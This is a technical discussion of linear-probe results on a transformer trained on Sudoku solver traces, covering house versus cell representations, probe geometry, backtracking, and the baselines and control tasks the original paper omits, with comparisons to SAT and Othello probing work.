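To look for information about the whole board, Kniazev and Fijalkow probed their eight-layer Sudoku network at the token that ends the clues, before any cell has been named.

Each layer has its own probes, fitted on 5,120 puzzles and scored on another 1,280. An earlier forum post about the same network describes probes for a simpler target, whether a cell is filled or empty.

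| Target | Number of probes | Best score | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell filled or empty | 81 | AUC of 1.0 | Layers 3 to 6 |
| Digit in a filled cell | 81 | About 80% accuracy | Plateau in the middle layers |
| Basic candidate in an empty cell | 729 | Exact match of 1.0 | Layers 4 to 6, clearly worse at layer 8 |
| Digit present in a house | 243 | Exact match of 1.0 | Layer 4 onwards |

The probes for a cell's digit are right 80% of the time, far above the 11% expected from guessing, but the probes for candidates and houses (rows, columns and boxes) make almost no mistakes on the same boards. The weaker result is surprising because a cell's digit is the most basic fact about a Sudoku board, and the clue tokens contain it explicitly.

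The weak score of the digit-in-cell probes suggests that the network itself combines information from individual cells to work out houses and candidates. Linear probes could do this from the raw board, but if they were doing so here, the digit-in-cell probes would be perfect too.

### How house facts alone can give 80%

A probe can often identify the digit in a filled cell without any record of that cell's contents. The digit must appear in the cell's row, column and box, so the probe can score each digit by how many of these three houses contain it and pick the digit with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of facts about which houses contain the digit, so a linear probe can compute it.

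The method fails when digits tie. In the easy puzzle, R5C1 holds a 7, and 7 gets three points. But 8 also gets three, because row 5 has an 8 in R5C9, column 1 has one in R8C1, and the middle-left box has one in R4C3.

Of the 32 clues in that puzzle, 14 have no tie, 14 have a tie between two digits, and 4 have a tie between three. Breaking ties at random would give

(14 + 14/2 + 4/3) / 32 = 70%.

Puzzles with fewer clues usually have fewer ties, so the figure should be higher for them. A score of about 80% is therefore roughly what a network should get if it stores house facts but no cell contents. This calculation uses only one puzzle, though, and the right comparison would be to repeat it on the 1,280 test boards.

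Another possible explanation is that the cell probes had too little training data. A cell provides an example of a digit only when it holds one. With 25 clues, a given cell is filled on about 31% of boards, or some 1,600 of the 5,120 training puzzles, so each digit appears there about 175 times, which is not much for fitting 576 weights per digit. A house probe can learn from all 5,120 boards. Training on more puzzles would help separate the two explanations, since extra data can't help a probe break a tie if the network hasn't stored the information needed to break it.

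The forum post reports an average AUC of 0.983 for the digit-in-cell probes, which is compatible with the 80% figure. To name the digit, a probe has to score it above all eight others. If each comparison came out right 98.3% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would come out right only 87% of the time.

### What the angles between probes add

High probe scores on both candidates and houses (rows, columns and boxes) don't show which of the two the network stores. A digit is a basic candidate in an empty cell exactly when it is absent from all three of the cell's houses. Conversely, as long as the board can still be solved, a house lacks a digit exactly when at least one of its empty cells has that digit as a candidate. Each kind of fact can be computed from the other with one sum and one threshold, so probes would score perfectly on both if the network stored either kind cleanly.

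The probes' weight vectors provide further evidence. Suppose again that the house facts have perpendicular directions, each of length 1, and that a candidate probe is minus the sum of three of them. Write r₅ for "row 5 holds a 4", c₆ for "column 6 holds a 4" and b₅ for the same fact about the central box. The probe for a 4 in R5C6 should then point along

−(r₅ + c₆ + b₅),

which has length √3. The probe for a 4 in R5C2 should point along −(r₅ + c₂ + b₄). Only r₅ appears in both, so the product of the two vectors is 1, and dividing by √3 × √3 gives a cosine of 1/3. Two shared houses give 2/3 in the same way, and none gives 0.

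The measured averages at layer 6 come close to these values, but most of this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the network instead stored the raw board, with a separate perpendicular direction for every cell and digit, and the probe weighted each of a cell's 20 peers equally, the cosine between two probes would be the number of peers the cells share, divided by 20. Two cells in the same row but different boxes share 7 peers, which gives 0.35. Two cells in the same row and box share 13, which gives 0.65.

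The two accounts make different predictions for pairs of cells that share no house but lie in neighbouring parts of the grid. R1C1 and R2C4, for example, have six peers in common, because each cell's row runs through the other's box. The raw-board account predicts a cosine of 0.30 for this pair, and the house account predicts 0.

| What two cells share | Predicted from house facts | Predicted from the raw board | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
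|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row and box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Column and box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Row only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Column only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Box only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| No house, but boxes one above the other | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| No house, but boxes side by side | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
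| None of these | 0 | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

The three right-hand columns show the averages that Kniazev and Fijalkow measured between probes for the same digit. At layer 6, the averages for neighbouring pairs are 0.05 and 0.06, close to the house prediction and far from the raw-board prediction. Giving double weight to peers that share two houses with the cell would lower the raw-board prediction only to 0.25.

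A second check works even if rows, columns and boxes aren't equally strong. If their directions are perpendicular but differ in length, the cosine between cells that share only a row is the row's squared length divided by the sum of all three squared lengths. The same holds for columns and boxes, so the three cosines must add up to 1. They add up to 1.005 at layer 6 but 1.26 at layer 3, so this simple description doesn't yet hold at layer 3.

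However, these are angles between probes, and a probe's weights need not point in the direction the activations move when a fact changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes the two in an appendix, calling the direction from which a concept is easiest to read a "filter" and the direction in which the activations move a "pattern". A filter may differ from the pattern in order to cancel noise.

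A probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the corresponding pattern. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on two language models to predict whether a hidden state, copied into another run, would lead to the correct answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the corresponding pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that a probe can still work when its vector is almost perpendicular to the feature's storage vector.

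The table supports the view that candidates are *read* as sums over houses, but it is weaker evidence about how the network writes them. The usual remedy is to subtract the average activation without the fact from the average with it. In Sudoku, a 4 placed in row 5 also lands in a column and a box, so the boards would have to be balanced to make those other facts cancel out.

### From one layer to the next

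A new probe after each layer shows where a fact is readable, but not whether it stays in the same place. For that, one can keep a probe fixed and apply it to another layer. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a probe w trained after layer 4 gives the following result after layer 6:

w·x₆ = w·x₄ + w·(everything that layers 5 and 6 added).

The probe keeps working if the last term is small, or if it is about the same on every board and the threshold can offset it. If the probe fails, the information may still be there along a different direction, which a newly trained probe would find.

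Kniazev and Fijalkow report a sharp transition at layer 4, which they say separates the layers that build the house representation from those that use it. The separately trained probes show the same timing, with house scores becoming nearly perfect at that layer. The angles take slightly longer to settle. At layer 4, cells that share a row and a box still have an average cosine of 0.74, compared with 0.58 for cells that share a column and a box, and the two averages converge only at layer 6. The house directions also stay informative in the solving trace long after the clues end.

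At layer 8, the house probes are still perfect, but the candidate probes are not. This is harder to explain if candidates follow from house facts.

This is probably because a house probe can be perfectly accurate as long as its output falls on the right side of the threshold. Suppose the output is positive when the digit is present and negative when it is absent, but varies in size. A digit that is absent from all three houses might get −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, which add up to −0.6. A digit that is present in the row but absent from the other two houses might get +0.2, −3 and −3, which add up to −5.8. All six outputs have the correct sign, but the total makes the second digit look more absent than the first, even though only the first is a candidate. Adding house facts together works only if each one has roughly the same strength from board to board.

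That condition could easily fail in the last layer, which produces the scores for the next move. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much simpler task. It trained small transformers on random walks across a grid that had to end at set points. Straight after attention, the residual stream held the walker's position and the time elapsed, which is enough to predict the rest of the walk. Later processing turned this into probabilities for the next step alone. If layer 8 of the Sudoku network similarly represents the cells it is about to fill at the expense of the others, that would explain why the candidate probes get worse there, but nobody has tested this directly.

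### Does the network represent houses and not cells?

Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that their network "does not represent the board state cell by cell". Their evidence supports this well for the digit in each filled cell, at the token that ends the clues, but the conclusion is too strong for cells in general.

The filled-or-empty probes show most clearly that the network must store something about individual cells as well as house facts. House facts don't determine which cells are filled. In the earlier example, moving two 1s changed whether four cells were filled but left every house fact unchanged. The probes therefore couldn't be perfect if the network had kept only house facts.

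The rules of Sudoku amount to 324 requirements, since each of the 81 cells must receive a digit and each of the 27 houses must receive all nine digits. Together, the filled-or-empty flags and the house facts record which requirements the clues have already met. A digit can go in a cell if four requirements are still unmet, one for the cell and one each for its row, column and box. It would be more accurate to say that the network tracks constraints, most of which concern houses.

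Such a list also contains everything needed to continue. Take a board with a 1 in R1C1 and R2C4, and a 2 in R1C4 and R2C1. Swapping the 1s and 2s leaves the same cells filled and the same digits in every row, column and box. The two boards therefore have exactly the same candidates in every empty cell and the same ways to finish. The solver would write traces for them in the same way, so a network that predicts those traces gains nothing at this point by remembering which board it saw. (Undoing a wrong guess is different, because the network then has to know which digits to take back.)

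Othello is a useful contrast because the contents of each square affect which later moves are legal. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which it then flips. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a network trained on Othello moves stores the board tile by tile, marking each tile as empty, the current player's or the opponent's. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes for these labels were right 90.8% of the time after the first layer and 99.5% by the sixth, with no plateau like the one at 80% in Sudoku.

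The Othello work also shows that probe results depend heavily on the experimenter's choice of labels. The linear encoding there tracks whose disc it is rather than its colour. In Sudoku, the better labels describe a different unit of the puzzle. A middling probe score can therefore mean that the network encodes a fact poorly, or that it encodes the same information in terms of something the experimenter didn't label.

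The network still has access to the digits in the clue cells, because each clue remains as a token at an earlier position and any attention head can attend to it. The probes examine only the vector at the end of the clues, which acts as a kind of summary. The recurrent solver that Rodrigues and Kang studied has a separate vector for every cell, and linear probes on its main state read the cell's digit with 98.5% to 98.9% accuracy. Having a separate vector for each cell may account for some of the difference between the two networks.

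### Is the width of the network the reason?

A space of 576 dimensions has room for 243 independent house directions but not for 729 cell-digit ones. This alone doesn't show that the network stores houses because cells don't fit.

The house facts need even fewer dimensions than their number suggests. In any three boxes that lie side by side, the number of rows holding a 7 equals the number of boxes holding one, since each 7 has its own row and its own box. The same is true of columns in three stacked boxes. This gives six equalities for each digit, which leave 189 values that can vary independently. Adding the filled-or-empty flags brings the total to 249, still less than half the available width.

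But the cell-digit facts might fit as well. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once, because nearly perpendicular directions then interfere little. Garg and colleagues prove that, for linear readout, the width needed grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the total number. A board with 25 clues has 25 active cell-digit facts out of 729. The square of 25 is 625, already close to the network's width of 576 before including the logarithm and the unknown constants, so we can't tell from this result whether 576 dimensions would be enough. The result also covers arbitrary combinations of features, whereas the rules of Sudoku exclude most combinations.

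Training wider networks would test these explanations fairly directly. If the network leaves out the digits in filled cells for lack of room, a network with 1,000 dimensions should store them, and the digit-in-cell probes should improve. If it leaves them out because they don't affect the rest of the trace, the extra width should change little.

The results so far come from one architecture of one size, trained on one type of puzzle. Kniazev and Fijalkow also did not test networks trained on traces without backtracking. Architecture could matter a good deal. In the grid-walker experiments, recurrent networks predicted the next step as well as the transformers did, but they didn't develop a separate stage that laid out the walker's position. Another good test would be a puzzle with differently shaped regions, where the probe directions should follow those regions instead of the 3×3 boxes.

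## Decoding eliminations, guesses and dead ends during solving

The probes described so far mostly read the board at the end of the clues, before the network has written any placement. Candidate sets shrink during solving, and a probe could track them for either of two reasons. The network may propagate constraints internally, removing candidates over several rounds before it writes the next move, or it may only keep a summary of the board and update it after each written placement.

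In the easy puzzle, the forced 4 in R5C6 leaves only 7 for R9C6. A network that chains deductions could represent R9C6 as a 7 as soon as it has processed the clues, while one that only summarises the board would keep both 4 and 7 as candidates there until the trace contains a 4 in one of R9C6's houses. Either network could produce perfect probe scores for basic candidates, because the one that chains deductions could store those candidates too.

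### Chaining deductions or writing them down

Within one pass, each layer can build only on what earlier layers computed, so eight layers allow only a short chain of deductions. Writing placements removes this limit, because a new pass starts at the first layer after each one.

Work on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) makes the difference precise. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause holds. A clause is a list of alternatives, such as "a is true or b is false", at least one of which must hold. Once all but one have failed, the last must hold. Applying this rule repeatedly is called unit propagation. A naked single is an example, because eight of a cell's nine alternatives have failed.

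Pan, Ganesh and colleagues proved in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) that a seven-layer transformer can decide SAT problems with three alternatives per clause, up to any fixed size, by writing out its guesses, deductions and backtracking. Each pass checks all the clauses against the values written so far, so the network can make many deductions at once. But a newly forced value can force others only after the network has written it down.

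The Sudoku network of Kniazev and Fijalkow could work in the same way, since basic candidates are enough to find its next forced move.

### Frozen probes along the trace

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the board summary keeps the same form during solving by applying the house probes they had trained at the end of the clues, unchanged, to every later position. Exact match fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled, but AUC stayed near 1.0 for layers 4 to 7 and dipped only to about 0.98 for layer 8. The probes still ranked present digits above absent ones, but their thresholds were wrong.

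According to the paper, this happens because the base rates shift while the thresholds stay fixed. A house lacks one digit for each of its empty cells, and every cell lies in three houses, so a board with k empty cells has 3k absent digits among its 243 house facts. The share of "absent" facts therefore falls from 60% with 49 empty cells, as in the easy puzzle, to 6% with five.

Base rates alone can't be the whole explanation, however, because a probe that separates the two groups perfectly will go on doing so however many cases each group contains. The scores must move as well. In this made-up case, a positive score means "present":

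| Board | Present digits | Absent digits | Correct answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 empty cells | 96, each scoring +3 | 147, each scoring −3 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 empty cells, same scores | 228, each scoring +3 | 15, each scoring −3 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 empty cells, all scores 4 lower | 228, each scoring −1 | 15, each scoring −7 | 6% | 1 |

The measurements suggest something like the last row. At the end of the trace, the mean squared error of the layer 8 probes approaches 1, its maximum, which can happen only if they give nearly every correct answer a probability close to zero. This may be because the probes also respond to how full the board is. Fullness varies much less among boards that hold only clues, so training would hardly have penalised the probes for responding to it.

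Refitting only the threshold for each number of empty cells would show how much of the lost exact match can be recovered. The AUC suggests that most of it can. This is good evidence that the network updates its house facts along the same directions throughout the trace, but it doesn't show chained deduction, because each fact follows directly from the clues and placements already written.

### After a failed guess

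Backtracking is a harder test of the board summary because, after a [pop], the network has to remove the failed branch's digits from its house facts. The published curves group positions by the number of empty cells and don't separate out positions that follow a [pop].

The forum post about this network describes a case where R6C7 has two candidates, 1 and 5. The network guesses 5, reaches a contradiction, backtracks and guesses 1.

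| Position in the trace | Probe output for 5 in column 7 |
|---|---|
| First [push], before the guess of 5 | Possible |
| Second [push], after the guess has failed | Excluded |
| Just after the guess of 1 | Possible |

The middle output is wrong about the board, since column 7 no longer contains a 5 and still needs one. The failed guess proves only that the 5 doesn't go in R6C7. But the error could be useful if the network stores candidates through house facts, because marking 5 as present in column 7 is one way to keep the network from guessing 5 in R6C7 again. The mark is no longer needed once R6C7 holds a 1.

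The network may also have been slow to erase the failed branch. Checking the other digits placed in that branch could settle this. If they also appear as excluded from their houses at the second [push], the exclusion of 5 is probably a leftover. The post gives only this one example and calls the result preliminary. It announced a later part on how the network backtracks, but the paper by Kniazev and Fijalkow reports no probes for backtracking.

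### Recognising a dead end

A network also has to detect when a branch has failed. Some dead ends are visible because an empty cell has no candidates left, and a board summary is enough to detect these. A dead end is hidden when every cell still has a candidate but no solution exists, and detecting it takes further deduction or search.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies how small transformers trained on solver traces, mainly for SAT, handle visible dead ends. A separate program did the unit propagation and wrote the full current state into every step. The network only had to choose the next guess or backtrack, and whether to backtrack depends only on the current state.

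Yet the network's choices also depended on the steps that led to the current state. For 28,420 pairs of identical SAT states with different histories, its most probable action was the same only 71% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since several guesses can be equally good. But the network also got worse at deciding whether to backtrack when the experimenters removed the history. A version with attention to earlier steps blocked made identical choices in each pair, as its design guarantees. It solved 93.4% of problems when given only the current state, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary network.

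So a probe could decode dead ends perfectly from a Sudoku network that backtracks for some other reason, such as the number of moves since its last guess. The network must still use its history, though, because its trace never restates the board. Phua and colleagues also tried to train a detector for hidden dead ends, but it didn't help, and they leave the problem open.

### Finding a cell and computing its digit

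To place a forced digit, a network must first find a cell that has one. Shah and colleagues separated the two tasks by having the solver choose each cell and the network predict only the digit. This raised the share of cells filled correctly from 94.23% to 99.02%. In one failure where the network chose the cells itself, it put a wrong digit in a hard cell while an easy cell was available elsewhere.

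The hint helps much less if the network hasn't learned the deductions. A network trained on the same puzzles with the cells in random order improved by only about three percentage points, to 54.57%. The solver-order network's gap of nearly five points probably overstates how often it chooses badly, because one wrong digit makes later mistakes more likely.

The 99.02% score is indirect evidence of deduction within a pass, because some of these digits depend on removals that the trace omits. But the average doesn't show how often the network makes up for the omitted removals. If only 1% of placements depended on them, a network that got all of those placements wrong could still score 99%. A separate score for those placements would be much more informative.

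### What SAT networks compute

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a network called NeuroSAT only to predict whether a SAT problem has a solution. It keeps one vector for each variable and one for its negation, and updates them over 26 rounds of message passing. To recover a solution, the researchers sorted the final vectors into two clusters, labelled one true and the other false, and then tried the reverse. This worked for 70% of the solvable test problems, each with 40 variables.

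The decoder never saw a solution during training, so it can't have learned to do the deduction itself. But the result doesn't show unit propagation. In the run that Selsam and colleagues plot, the true and false vectors stay mixed until near the end and then separate abruptly. If the network were fixing variables one after another, the clusters should grow gradually. The plot shows only two dimensions out of 128, though, so gradual progress might not be visible in it.

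A transformer can also solve a deduction problem without propagation. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a two-layer network that decides SAT problems with two literals per clause, ten clauses and at most five variables, with 99.76% accuracy. The first layer gathers each clause's two literals. In the second, 34 neurons respond to whether particular settings of the variables satisfy the formula, and strong activity in any one of them produces the answer "satisfiable". Five variables have only 32 possible settings, so the network can cover them all by brute force.

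To check this account, Palumbo and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with the predictions of a simple version of it, which changed the final answer for at most 0.3% of formulas. The account was less accurate about individual neurons, getting at least one of the 34 wrong on about 31% of formulas. Brute force on this scale is impossible for a Sudoku with 49 empty cells, but the example shows that high accuracy on a deduction task isn't enough to identify the model's method.

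### Deduction from layer to layer

The closest evidence for chaining within a pass comes from *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026), which uses a simpler kind of logic. Each problem consists of facts, rules such as "if A and B, then C", and a statement to prove. A problem's depth is the number of rounds of rule application it needs. Propagation with naked and hidden singles has the same form. "If R5C6 is 4, then R9C6 is not 4" is a rule with one premise, and a naked single is a rule with eight premises, one for each excluded digit.

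Vompa and Tammet probed an eight-layer network by rotating each layer's activations to line up with those of the last layer, then applying the network's own output weights for "provable" and "unprovable". They did not train a classifier on the answers. For problems of depth 6, the answer settled by about layer 3 when every rule had one premise, but only at about layer 6 when every rule had three.

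This pattern makes sense if the network can merge simple rules. From "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", it can form "if A, then C", so the length of the chain it can cover doubles with each layer. Rules with several premises are much harder to merge, so the network would have to derive one fact after another. In deeper networks, the probe also increasingly picked out intermediate conclusions at their own positions in the problem.

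Vompa and Tammet acknowledge gaps in the evidence. Neither method fits all the results, since merging rules wouldn't make the intermediate conclusions readable. Matching the accuracy of written reasoning took up to 128 layers, although six steps should need far fewer. The probes show only when an answer becomes readable, not whether later layers use the intermediate facts.

### A probe target for chained elimination

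A similar test for Sudoku needs facts that follow from the board only after several rounds of eliminating candidates. For example, after the first three placements in Norvig's hard puzzle, a naked triplet in the bottom left box leads to a naked pair, which leads to a 7 in row 1.

| Fact to decode before the next move | Position in the chain |
|---|---|
| 8 can't go in R8C2 | First removal |
| 7 can't go in R1C2 | Second removal |
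| 7 must go in R1C3 | Placement that follows |

The first two digits are still basic candidates, so a network that stores only basic candidates would represent both as possible. If the network chains eliminations, the first wrong digit's removal should become readable at an earlier layer than the second's. If it computes the solution directly, as Komissarov found in a network given easier puzzles, both removals could become readable at the same layer.

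The test also needs matched boards on which the chain breaks. For example, if R7C1 could also take a 6, the triplet would no longer exist and 8 would remain possible in R8C2, even though that cell's basic candidates are the same as before. A probe that outputs "excluded" on both boards has learned some other cue.

Nobody appears to have published such a test on a Sudoku network. The traces used by Shah and colleagues would suit it better than those of Kniazev and Fijalkow, whose solver guesses at this point. A solver that applies the triplet and pair rules would write the 7 in R1C3 without recording either removal, so working out the removals internally would help a network trained on its traces predict the 7.

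## Baselines and controls for linear and nonlinear probes

At layers 4 to 6 of Kniazev and Fijalkow's network, linear probes predict every basic candidate correctly. To judge how much of this accuracy comes from the network, we need to know how well a similar probe would do without it. In each control below, we replace one part of the experiment, such as the activations, the labels or the test boards, and see whether the score drops.

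### Constant answers and the raw board

The simplest baseline is the majority-class score, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the easy puzzle, the 49 empty cells give 441 cell-digit pairs, of which only 159 are basic candidates, so a probe that always answers "no" is right 64% of the time. The baseline is even higher for house facts late in a trace, when nearly every digit is present.

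Exact match avoids this problem because every empty cell on a solvable board has at least one candidate, so a probe that always answers "no" never gets a whole cell right. Constant answers therefore can't explain the published scores of 1.0.

A linear probe given the 729 board entries directly, with no network involved, can score 100% on basic candidates, because they depend only on a thresholded sum of those entries.

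Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns such comparisons into a number. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input already allows, the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the gap between them is the headroom. A probe then recovers this share of the headroom:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A baseline probe on the raw board already scores 100% for basic candidates, so even a perfect score on the network's activations can't show that the network did more than pass the board along.

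Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) met the same problem in *Emergent World Representations* when they probed a network trained on Othello moves. A square is occupied once someone has played there, so occupancy is a linear function of the moves. They therefore probed for whether each square was black, white or empty, rather than for occupancy separately, because captures make a disc's colour much harder to compute. Basic candidates in Sudoku are more like occupancy than disc colour.

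### Adding up the clue vectors

The raw board has 729 entries, while the network must fit what it keeps into 576 numbers. A fairer baseline is the sum of the vectors that represent the clue tokens at the network's input. Suppose training had given each token [RrCc=d] the vector

e(r, c, d) = row(r, d) + column(c, d) + box(k, d) + cell(r, c),

where k is the cell's box and all the terms point in perpendicular directions. In the sum over the clues, row(5, 7) appears once if row 5 holds a 7 and is missing otherwise. The other terms work the same way. The sum therefore contains every house fact and shows which cells are filled, but it doesn't record which digit is in which cell.

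Such a sum would reproduce the whole pattern of probe scores, which are perfect for filled cells, houses and candidates but weaker for the digit in a cell. If the three house terms had equal length, the sum would also produce the cosines of 1/3, 2/3 and 0 between candidate probes. One attention head that spread its weight evenly over the clues could compute the sum, apart from a scaling factor.

Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report how the input vectors are arranged, but the vectors that the network uses to score its output tokens are arranged by house. Two tokens with the same digit in the same row have a cosine similarity of 0.2, two that also share a box have 0.37, and unrelated tokens are nearly perpendicular. A similar arrangement at the input would make this baseline very hard to beat. The network probably needs more than one step, since the probes become perfect only at layer 4. But it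 could still be gathering clues over several layers without deducing anything from them.

Gathering the clues would still be an achievement, because nothing in the token vocabulary marks R5C6 and R9C6 as cells in the same column. A probe on the raw board learns this from its labels, whereas a network that keeps house facts and drops cell contents must have learned it in training. Such a network also gathers the clues before a cell to fill appears in the trace, which Shah and colleagues' results could not show. But gathering the clues doesn't show that the network turned the house facts into candidates or eliminated any digit through a chain of deductions.

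### An untrained network

Probing a network with random weights shows how much information a probe can recover without training the network. In Othello, always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. Linear probes on Li and colleagues' untrained network had error rates of 26.7% to 28.9%, depending on the layer, and the best linear probe on the trained network had an error rate of 20.4%. Most of the best probe's improvement over the constant answer therefore did not require training the network.

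A probe would probably also recover candidates well from an untrained Sudoku network. The network would assign 729 random vectors in 576 dimensions, so the vectors would interfere and the probe should fall short of 100%. If the probe reached 95%, training could add at most five percentage points to its accuracy.

A network with restricted training is a closer comparison than an untrained one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained an Othello network "myopically", so that the activations at each position were optimised only for the next move. Probes recovered much less of the board from this network than from an ordinary one. However, its training was less stable and it predicted moves less well, which may explain part of the difference.

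### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The language model had no reason to encode these labels, so a probe could predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define

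selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real labels. The large nonlinear probe gives the weakest evidence about the language model, because it does almost as well on labels it had to memorise.

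This recipe doesn't transfer directly to Sudoku, because boards don't recur as words do. If each board had its own random label, every probe would be at chance on new boards. A better control would keep the candidate rule but change which cells count as peers. The experimenter shuffles the 81 cells once, treats the rows, columns and boxes of the shuffled grid as false houses, and calls a digit "possible" in a cell if none of that cell's 20 false peers contains the digit.

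A linear probe on the raw board can score 100% on both the real and the false candidates, so its selectivity is 0. Facts about the real houses don't determine the false candidates, so a probe on a network that stores mainly those facts should score much lower on the false candidates than on the real ones. High selectivity would then be evidence that the network had learned the real houses.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on the grounds that predicting random word labels is rather trivial, since the best model only has to memorise them. False houses partly avoid this problem because they keep the form of the real rule. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. In Sudoku they easily could, since a probe might score highly on false candidates just because the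 network stores every cell's digit.

A control can also target a specific shortcut. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's copied-state experiments, states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. They therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

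A probe for naked singles could rely on the count of digits already in the cell's houses. Shuffling the labels among cells with the same count would show how much the probe detects beyond it.

### Description-length probing

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. Description-length probing, the method of *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), accounts for this difference in its score, which is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations.

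One scheme sends the labels in batches. After each batch, both sides train a probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next batch. A label costs −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it probability p, so a good prediction makes the label cheap. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and each costs one bit until the probe works, after which the probe gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9:

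| Labels needed before the probe works | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits |
| 500 | 500 + 500 × 0.152 = 576 bits |

Both probes are equally accurate, but the target is much easier to learn from the first set of activations. This difference could help distinguish activations that encode house facts from those that encode only the raw board. To predict a candidate from the raw board, a probe must find the 20 relevant peers. If the activations already encode house facts, the probe needs only three of them, so it should learn from fewer boards.

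### Boards unlike the training boards

Probes can also rely on patterns that the training and test boards happen to share. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) gives an example from a robot-control model probed for how much of a task remained. A linear probe explained 95% of the variance. In a control, even large nonlinear probes did much better on the true labels than on shuffled ones.

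The experimenters then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same. The robot was no longer making progress on the task in the instruction, but the linear probe's output hardly changed. The probe had probably learned to rely only on the images.

The Sudoku equivalent is to change a single clue. In the easy puzzle, the 1 in R4C4 is the only clue that excludes a 1 from R5C6, so deleting it should change the probe's output for that candidate from "no" to "yes". This test would expose a probe that relies on typical puzzle patterns. But it would not distinguish the network's activations from the raw board as a source of the answer, because the simple sum over board entries also passes.

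### What the Sudoku paper leaves out

Kniazev and Fijalkow report none of these controls in full.

| Control | Explanation it tests | In the paper? | What it would mean for the perfect candidate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | The probe gives a constant answer | No | Can't explain it |
| Raw board | The probe does the elimination itself | No | Would match it |
| Sum of clue vectors | The network only gathers clues | No | Might match it |
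| Untrained network | The architecture alone passes on enough | No | Probably wouldn't quite match it |
| Control task | The probe could fit other rules equally well | No | Unknown |
| Description length | The probe needs a lot of training data | No | Unknown |
| Unlike boards | The probe relies on typical puzzle patterns | Partly | Unknown for new kinds of puzzle |

The frozen house probes kept an AUC near 1.0 as the board filled up. The paper also compares layers, which shows at which layer the information becomes readable but not what produced it. Kniazev and Fijalkow point out that candidates are a linear function of house facts, but don't mention that candidates are also a linear function of the raw board.

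The missing baselines only slightly weaken the claim that the network organises its information by house, because that claim rests on the angles between probes and on the weaker scores for individual cells, and a raw-board probe would not reproduce those scores. The missing baselines matter more if a reader takes the perfect candidate score as evidence that the network eliminates candidates.

### Linear and nonlinear probes in Othello

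Both linear and nonlinear probes can go wrong, as work on Othello shows. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves and probed it for the contents of each square. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with one hidden layer were almost perfect, so they concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe predicted the board state more accurately than the nonlinear one had.

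| Lowest error at any layer | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | – | 0.4% |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 26.7% | 63.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, untrained network | 25.4% | – |

The two linear baselines for untrained networks differ widely. One has an error of 63.0%, which is worse than always answering "empty", so that probe was probably badly fitted or scored differently.

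The change of labels matters because a disc's colour depends on two facts at once:

| Whose disc is it? | Who is about to move? | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | Black |
| Yours | White | Black |
| Mine | White | White |
| Yours | Black | White |

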